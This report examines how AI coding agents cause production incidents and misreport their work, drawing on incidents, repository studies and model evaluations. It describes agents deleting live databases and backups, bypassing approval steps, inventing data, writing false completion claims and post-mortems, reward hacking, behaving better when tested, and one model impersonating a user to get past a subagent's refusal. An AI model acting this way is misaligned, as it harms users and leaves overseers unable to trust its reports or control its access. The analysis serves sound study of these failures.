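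If some agent-written changes carry no trace of the agent, comparing traced changes with the rest understates the difference between agents' and people's fault rates. Suppose agents write 60 of every 100 changes, and 20 of those 60 have a trace. If 10% of agents' changes and 5% of people's are faulty, faults will appear in 10% of the traced changes and 7.5% of the rest, because half of the rest also came from agents. The agents' fault rate is double the human rate but appears only a third higher.

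Segal and colleagues looked for traces of agents in commits that security advisories refer to, but the agent may have helped fix the vulnerability in those commits rather than introduced it.

### A deleted database and a false claim about recovery

The best-known incident happened in July 2025, when the investor Jason Lemkin spent more than 100 hours building a business application with an agent from the software company Replit. On the eighth day, he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with "fake data, fake reports" and false statements about a unit test, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database, Tom's Hardware reported.

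Lemkin's organisation, SaaStr, published its own account. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty, so it may have taken the empty results to mean that there was no data. Lemkin had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. But nothing enforced that instruction, and the application used one database for both development and live data.

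The agent then falsely said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin restored the data himself, within a couple of hours according to The Stack, but SaaStr says the claim nearly prevented the recovery. Trying the rollback was enough to disprove the claim, without inspecting any code.

SaaStr describes the agent as trying to conceal the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. That would explain the false claim about recovery without any intent to deceive, but not the invented data, which Lemkin had complained about before he discovered the deletion.

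Most of the details come from one user, but Masad publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. He promised a refund and a post-mortem, NDTV reported. Replit also began separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode for the agent, according to Fortune (2025). Separate databases would have protected the live records no matter how badly the agent reported its work.

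### A $2,200 token priced at $1.12

Moonwell is a lending service that accepts cryptocurrency as security for loans. It relies on an oracle, a component that supplies token prices. In February 2026, the oracle valued the token cbETH at $1.12 when its market price was about $2,200. The error came from a pull request that a Moonwell contributor submitted with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*.

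One cbETH is worth slightly more than one unit of the cryptocurrency ether, so $1.12 was probably its price in ether, mislabelled as dollars. The mistake may have amounted to this:

```python
price_usd = cbeth_in_eth                 # 1.12
price_usd = cbeth_in_eth * eth_in_usd    # correct: about 2,200
```

Like the milliseconds in the login example, 1.12 is a valid number, so the code can run without an error. Any tests or review the change went through also failed to catch the mistake. Comparing the new price with the market price before deployment would have exposed it.

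Traders and automated programs found a misconfigured oracle at Moonwell, a lending protocol, and rushed to exploit it. Borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH they had put up as security, worth about $2.4 million at the market price. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in debts it could not recover, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

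The co-author line does not show whether Claude or the contributor wrote the faulty code. A security auditor who first blamed Claude later said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake. Moonwell had lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025, when it mispriced a different asset. The February loss is therefore a clear case of harm from AI-assisted code, but weak evidence that using AI made such a loss more likely.

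### Advice from an outdated wiki

An AI tool can also cause an outage without changing anything itself. In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a week, and internal documents linked them to the company's AI projects, according to a Financial Times story summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

Amazon disputes much of this. It says the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon has an obvious interest in playing down AI's role, but it still confirms that false information from an AI tool contributed to an outage.

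The tool took the advice from a real wiki page rather than inventing it. The page was wrong, so a link to it would not necessarily have helped the engineer. Someone had to compare the advice with the current system before acting on it.

### False information or too much access?

Some widely reported incidents have little to do with hallucination. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether an honest agent with the same access could have done the same damage.

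In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, with a single request to the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (lifeof_jer). When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A misunderstanding may have started the incident, but the damage was so severe because one request could delete both the data and the backups.

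Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a similar failure in late 2025. The Stack reported that Kiro bypassed approval steps and wiped a production environment, which took down a cost-tracking service in China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error and overly broad permissions.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1673* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which a developer asked a Gemini 3.5 agent for an authentication fix. The agent made sweeping changes and altered the site's routing, which took a live portal offline for 33 minutes. After the developer rolled back the changes by hand, the agent reportedly claimed to have restored the service itself and wrote a false post-mortem. This is one developer's account, and Google had not verified it.

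| Incident | False or mistaken information | Role of access | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Invented data, false claim about recovery | Agent could delete live data | Deleted records, later restored |
| Kiro | – | Overly broad permissions | 13-hour outage |
| Moonwell | Wrong token price | – | $1.78 million in bad debt |
| Amazon retail | Advice from an outdated page | – | Part in an outage |
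| PocketOS | Misunderstood task | One request could delete data and backups | 30-hour outage, lost data |
| Gemini | False account of the recovery | Agent could change live routing | 33-minute outage |

False information led directly to the harm at Moonwell and in Amazon's retail outage. At Replit and in the Gemini case, false reports added to the harm, but restricting the agent's access would have prevented the main damage.

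Six incidents can't show which cause is more common. A deleted database is hard to miss and makes a good news story, whereas a wrong figure in a report may never be noticed. News coverage therefore probably exaggerates the role of excessive access compared with hidden errors.

### 547 incidents reported on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas collected a larger set of cases from the issue trackers of 13 AI coding models and tools, where users report problems. They started with 16,586 issues, used three language models to narrow these down to 789, and confirmed 547 by hand as safety failures during ordinary use. The table shows some of the problems, and one incident can involve several of them.

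| Problem | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the user's instructions | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data or code | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassed access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
| Made an unsupported claim about its work | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forged evidence | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presented unsafe or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Called an invented function | 10 | 1.8% |
| Misused a real function | 9 | 1.6% |
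| Used an invented package | 1 | 0.2% |

Invented functions and packages are rare here, perhaps because they usually cause an error that the agent or developer fixes without filing a complaint. Misleading reports are much more common. In one case, an agent replaced working code against the user's instructions, and the new code crashed. The agent then invented a commit history that shifted the blame to the user.

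False beliefs also contributed to other kinds of failure. Al Hasan and Biswas identified hallucination about the state of a system or project as a contributing factor in 136 incidents (24.9%). In one near miss, an agent relied on an eight-day-old instruction file, concluded that a working login system was broken, and proposed deleting and rebuilding it. The agent later wrote that this "would have broken a working production system".

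Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical in severity. They recorded data loss in 170 and a security breach in 101. They caution that their collection can't show how often agents fail, because people are more likely to report serious failures than minor ones and the collection includes no successful sessions for comparison.

### What engineering leaders say

Surveys produce much more alarming numbers. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) reported that 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders surveyed at large American and British companies said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, a company that sells debugging software, sponsored the survey, and the research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code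 Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

The 81% is a share of companies, not of changes, so a company that deployed 10,000 AI-written changes and had one small incident counts the same as one with an outage every week. Large companies also have incidents with human-written code, so the figure doesn't show whether AI made incidents more frequent. The leaders also worked on complex, mission-critical software, where faults do especially serious harm.

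The survey also found that 93% of respondents had seen an AI hallucination lead to a wrong diagnosis of a problem. That result concerns debugging rather than the code that caused the problem, and it suits a company that sells debugging help. The survey is useful evidence that engineering leaders are worried, but it doesn't measure how many faults agents introduce.

In November, *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reported on a study which concluded that verification "has not kept pace" with the use of AI. Shipping AI-written code is not itself a fault, so the study, too, is mainly evidence of how teams judge their own checks.

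### Debt, churn and vulnerabilities

Repository studies rely less on opinion because they follow the code itself. He and colleagues summarise several from 2025 and 2026, with mixed results. Some found that AI-written code adds technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder). Another found that agents' code has more churn (developers rewrite or delete more of it). A study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor found faster work at first but greater complexity in the long term. However, a controlled experiment found that code written with AI help was no harder for other developers to extend later.

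These studies mostly measure how easy code is to maintain, not whether it works. Developers may rewrite correct code because the requirements changed, and a tidy function can return the wrong price. But complex code makes faults harder to find, so the results give some reason to expect more hidden errors over time.

Al Hasan and Biswas cite two studies which found that language models introduce common security weaknesses into open-source projects, such as database queries that an attacker can manipulate. The studies attribute these weaknesses to the models' training code. People wrote most of that code, so the findings do not show that AI-written code has more of these weaknesses than human-written code.

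### Twice as many pull requests, but no rise in the share of reverts

A study by He and colleagues provides the strongest evidence against the idea that agents are filling production with faulty code. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
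|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

Code received less human review as its volume grew. *Comprehension Audits* also found this elsewhere, with human comments per thousand lines falling to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the rest.

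Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests than before. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because the earlier one broke something. With AI use at its April 2026 level, each developer opened about 1.4 times as many reverts but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. If agents' code were much worse than people's, the share of reverts should have risen.

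The total number of reverts therefore still rose. A company that ships twice as many changes at the same fault rate will have twice as many faults.

### What reverts miss

A team reverts a change only if someone notices a fault, connects it to that change and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. The error that kept users logged in for 42 days would probably go unnoticed. Developers who do find a fault may write a small correction instead of reverting the change, particularly if later code depends on it.

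The data may also miss errors that nobody had noticed yet. AI-written pull requests increased fastest after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old. The oversized cloud database described earlier went unnoticed for six months.

The measure also counts reverts without separating those that undid agent-written code from the rest. And the company had many new projects, generous AI budgets and staff keen to use the tools, so the same increase in AI-written code might cause more trouble elsewhere.

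Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. This could mean that AI-written code contained more faults or that developers finally had time to fix old ones. He et al. found that in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is evidence against a wave of quick repairs, but the comparison would miss faults that took longer to find or that a colleague fixed.

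### Why the result still matters

Despite these gaps, the result is hard to reconcile with a large rise in obvious failures. Suppose 2% of human changes and 4% of agents' changes need reverting. If agents write 90% of the changes, the share of all changes that need reverting should rise from 2% to 3.8%. The company saw no rise close to that size, even though people were reviewing less of the code. Automated review may have caught some of the faults, but any it caught did not reach production.

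Agents could have greatly increased the number of faults in production only if most of the extra faults go unnoticed or developers patch them without a revert, and both are possible. He and colleagues claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say they can't rule out problems that take longer to appear. A better test would link each bug fix to the change that introduced the fault, but they did not have the file-level data to do so.

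## Is the problem growing as models improve, and why does it persist?

The claim that hallucination is spreading can mean that agents make more errors per task, that more of their errors are hard to see, or that errors are more numerous because agents do more work. These can move in different directions, as in this invented example with at most one error per task:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
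| Tasks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors | 200 (20% of tasks) | 500 (10% of tasks) |
| Hidden errors | 50 (25% of errors) | 200 (40% of errors) |
| Hidden errors per 100 tasks | 5 | 4 |

Agents are now twice as reliable, but there are four times as many hidden errors. A developer who gives an agent the same amount of work as last year is slightly better off, but a company that gives agents five times as much work has far more errors to find.

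### What developers objected to

In the largest study of real sessions, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 in code editors such as Cursor and command-line agents such as Claude Code. GPT-5.4 picked out episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's work or corrected it, then discarded nearly half in a second pass because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

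Problems per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. This is good evidence against the idea that agents are making more errors per task, but changes in how people worked may explain part of the fall. Command-line sessions, which had 0.051 problems per message compared with 0.132 in editors, became more common later in the period. Tang and colleagues separate the trends for each type of problem by setting, but not the trend in the overall rate. Developers may also notice fewer errors when an agent works alone for longer.

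Inaccurate reports of the agent's own work made up 22.58% of episodes, and their share grew over time. The shift to the command line could explain this growth too, because such reports made up 26.66% of episodes there and 20.36% in editors. The share rose within each setting, but the rise was not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence of growth in another problem, agents breaking developers' explicit instructions. Its share rose significantly in both settings.

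False reports can make up a growing share of objections even as their number falls. Suppose 1,000 messages at first lead to 100 objections, 20 of them about false reports, and 1,000 later messages lead to 60 objections, 15 of them about false reports. The share rises from 20% to 25%, although the number falls from 20 to 15.

In one episode, a developer asked an agent to check every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got this error:

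```
SQL logic error: no such column: extra_ips (1)
```

The code relied on a database column that did not exist, which the developer discovered only by using the feature.

According to Tang and colleagues, 90.50% of the episodes led only to lost effort or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. These figures are reassuring about the problems developers catch, but they don't measure the harm from problems developers miss. The model that rated severity also agreed with the human experts only 64% of the time.

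Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those resolutions came after the developer objected. Agents corrected themselves in 2.99%. The study understates how often agents correct themselves because it includes an episode only if a developer objects or makes a correction, so it misses most mistakes that agents find and fix on their own.

### Comparing successive Claude models

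Developers publish their own comparisons in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card covers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions. It includes a measure of how often a model's final report clearly contradicts what the model did during a training task.

| Model | Reports that contradict the model's actions |
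|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46% |
| Later models before Mythos 5.1 | 0.16–0.30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% |

These rates can be compared with each other because they cover the same training environments and come from the same model judge. The rate fell by about 70% from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1, although at least one model in between had a slightly lower rate. The judge flagged only clear-cut cases, so these rates can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' much higher rate for real sessions.

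An evaluation in Anthropic's June 2026 system card produced much higher rates. According to Digital Applied (2026), models had to summarise coding sessions in which tests failed and features were missing. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Every session in this evaluation had failures to disclose, whereas many training tasks presumably did not.

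Anthropic also scores "false completion claims", in which a model says that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. In Anthropic's simulated sessions, Mythos 5.1 did better on this than earlier models, but it was broadly similar to recent models in leaving out important facts and failing to disclose lazy work. A measure that counts only false statements would therefore overstate the improvement. It would miss omissions like those in OverclaimBench, where many agents misled users by not mentioning files they had skipped.

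Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to detect this from the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit sessions with Mythos 5.2, a judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages do not show whether the awareness made the model more honest, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not measuring its effect.

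A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

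In other runs that peralice reviewed, Fable 5.2 misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. At first, peralice thought that the grader had wrongly accused the model of cheating. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5, although it takes obvious shortcuts much less often. The work took only a couple of days, so the conclusion needs confirmation.

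A model can leave work unfinished without making a false report. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that the model sometimes stops early on long tasks, especially at low and medium effort settings. It may list what remains, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. Stopping early can be annoying, but a user who gets a list of the remaining work is much less likely to accept the task as finished.

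These comparisons suggest that newer Claude models make fewer false claims per task, but they do not show that every kind of hallucination is declining. Churilov's 2026 rates for invented package names were close to those of commercial models from 2023 and 2024.

The total number of false reports can grow even if the rate falls. In training, the rate fell from 0.59% to 0.18%. If it had fallen as much in everyday use, the total would still have risen once agents did more than 3.3 times as much work. The developers studied by He and colleagues roughly doubled their pull requests, which would not be enough on its own, but many more people and companies may also have started using agents.

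### Why guessing pays

Lack of ability can't fully explain why false reports persist. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an account of Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions, reports that Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

One possible cause is that tests and training reward guessing more than admitting ignorance, as Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly averages 0.2 points by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

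Anthropic's results show why the scoring matters. Mythos 5.1 answered more factual questions from memory than Mythos 5, giving both more correct and more wrong answers. A test that counted only correct answers would favour Mythos 5.1. When wrong answers were taken into account, Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, though the difference was within the margin of error.

A coding agent can face the same incentive. If a grader checks only the final number, an agent that says its data is unusable scores no better than one that guesses wrongly, and a guess might be right. But this incentive doesn't explain silent ingestion, in which the agent doesn't detect that its data is incomplete. Rewarding agents for admitting doubt wouldn't help in those cases.

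### Rewards for looking finished

Developers also train coding agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader such as a set of tests or another model scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. NIST, the American standards agency, says developers must design these tasks carefully because models can find unintended ways to earn a high reward, known as reward hacking.

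Suppose an agent has done everything except the hardest part of a task. If it says so, the grader gives it 0.5 points. If it leaves out this fact, it gets 1 point when the grader misses the gap and 0.2 when the grader notices. A grader that misses 60% of such gaps gives these average scores:

```
admit the gap:   0.5
omit the gap:    0.6 × 1  +  0.4 × 0.2  =  0.68
```

Training would then reinforce the misleading report, even though nobody intended to reward it. A report that admits the gap would receive a higher reward on average only if the grader detects more than 62.5% of omissions.

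In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped parts of large tasks and then claimed to have finished. For example, when he asked it to reproduce a published experiment and test some further ideas, it often left out substantial parts without saying so. He describes the models as seeking "apparent success", and thinks the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check.

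The parts the models skipped were usually difficult, and it was hard to check whether they had been done. This fits Greenblatt's explanation, since ordinary carelessness would affect easy parts as well. But a model may also skip difficult parts because it can't do them. Greenblatt's evidence also comes mainly from his own use of two models on unusually hard tasks, and he expects much less of this behaviour when a developer works closely with an agent on ordinary software. He found Opus 4.6 better than Opus 4.5, and estimated a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his.

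Anthropic found more direct evidence that faulty rewards can teach bad habits. Some of its training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing common ones such as `admin123`. When Anthropic tested its models on other tasks that had not shown this flaw in training, every production Claude model tried to guess the login details every time. About half of the training environments for using a computer's graphical interface rewarded some kind of cheating or made it possible, so Anthropic removed them from future training until it could fix them.

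The result shows that a behavior can spread beyond the tasks where it was rewarded, although guessing a password is different from writing a false report. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* also describes exploits that carry over to new tasks.

However, blatant cheating rarely earned a reward in coding tasks. Anthropic looked for cases in which models obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task. In one large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward this way in about 0.06% of training episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. This weakens the case that rewards for blatant cheating are widespread, but the measure does not cover agents that score well by leaving unfinished work out of their reports.

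### Old knowledge and long sessions

Better training rewards would not solve every problem, because a model's information about software libraries stops at a certain date. For Mythos 5.1, that date is June 2026. Anthropic published the model's system card on 1 September, so this information already lacked the libraries' most recent changes. Each new model has more recent information, but that also becomes outdated while people use the model.

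Outdated knowledge seems to cause few of the problems that developers notice. Tang and colleagues describe agents that refused to use an available model, such as `gpt-oss:20b`, because their knowledge was out of date. They group these cases with others in which an agent's default behaviour overrides an explicit instruction, and the whole group makes up only 2.44% of episodes. Developers may not notice other effects of outdated knowledge, such as the silent change in pandas described earlier.

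Agents can also lose track of earlier decisions during long sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* attributes 4.30% of episodes to this. In some, the agent returned to a design the developer had replaced, or deleted something it had been told to keep. The true share could be higher, because the analysis could not identify a cause for 26.85% of all episodes, including almost half of those with inaccurate reports.

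Sometimes a model may stop because it is running out of room in its context window rather than because it has forgotten something. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 declare a task finished just before it filled its 200,000-token window. Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, tended to do this at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. He suggests that the models may have learned in training that running out of context is risky.

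A larger context window therefore seems to postpone the problem, which may return if people respond by assigning longer tasks. Anthropic says its simulated sessions have limited coverage of very long tasks, so the improvement in its scores may not extend to them.

### Mistake, habit or deception?

A false report may be a mistake, a habit learned in training or deliberate deception. These explanations lead to different predictions, although no single test is decisive.

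| Test | Mistake | Habit | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the work is finished | Repeats the claim unless it checks again | Often admits the gap | May continue to deny the gap |
| Change what the model believes a grader rewards | Little change | Little change | May change its report to suit |
| Examine its reasoning or internal activity | No sign that it knew | May show that it knew, but no plan | Shows a plan to mislead |

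When Greenblatt asked whether the model had followed all its instructions, it usually answered immediately that it had not. He had not seen an Anthropic model lie in a clear and obviously intentional way, and he attributes the overselling to habits and "subconscious" drives. The quick answer suggests that the model had the relevant information when it wrote the report, but the question may also have prompted it to look again or to agree with a user who seemed doubtful.

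Changing a model's beliefs about grading is a more controlled test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The model learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, but the two behaviors looked the same as long as the coin stayed in that place.

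When the grader rewards good work, a coding model whose goal is to do the task is hard to tell apart from one whose goal is a high score. The researchers therefore train the model on artificial documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. For example, one copy might learn that graders reward frank accounts of failure, and another that they reward confident claims of success. If the two copies then wrote different reports about the same unfinished work, their beliefs about the grader would explain the difference.

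In an online discussion, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, one of the researchers cites this study as more rigorous evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. The other side argues that Opus acts more as if it had an "overpowering urge", since it readily accepts that users dislike its exaggerated claims of success but keeps making them, which doesn't please users.

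Both sides could be right about different models. In peralice's experiment, telling the models that they were in a benchmark greatly reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 but hardly changed Fable 5.1's behavior. But the experiment measured shortcuts rather than false reports, so it is only indirect evidence about why models misreport their work.

The clearest case of an intentional falsehood comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's sessions. A user told Fable 5.1 to "post" a code review, but a subagent refused to post it because it had no direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 reasoned that a new subagent might treat the first message it received as the user's instruction. It then started one with a message that began "I am", followed by the user's name. The message also falsely said that the user had written the review. A permission check blocked the attempt.

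This nearly meets Shi and colleagues' standard for strategic deception, because the model worked out how a false message could serve its goal and then sent it. But it tried to deceive another agent in order to carry out the user's request, which is different from telling the user that unfinished work is complete.

Anthropic found models working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and no long-running plans to deceive. But when it examined Mythos 5.1's internal activity, it found cases of "knowing fabrication", as it had with earlier models, so some false statements are not simple mistakes. Anthropic's evidence does not show how many false reports in everyday coding are made knowingly.
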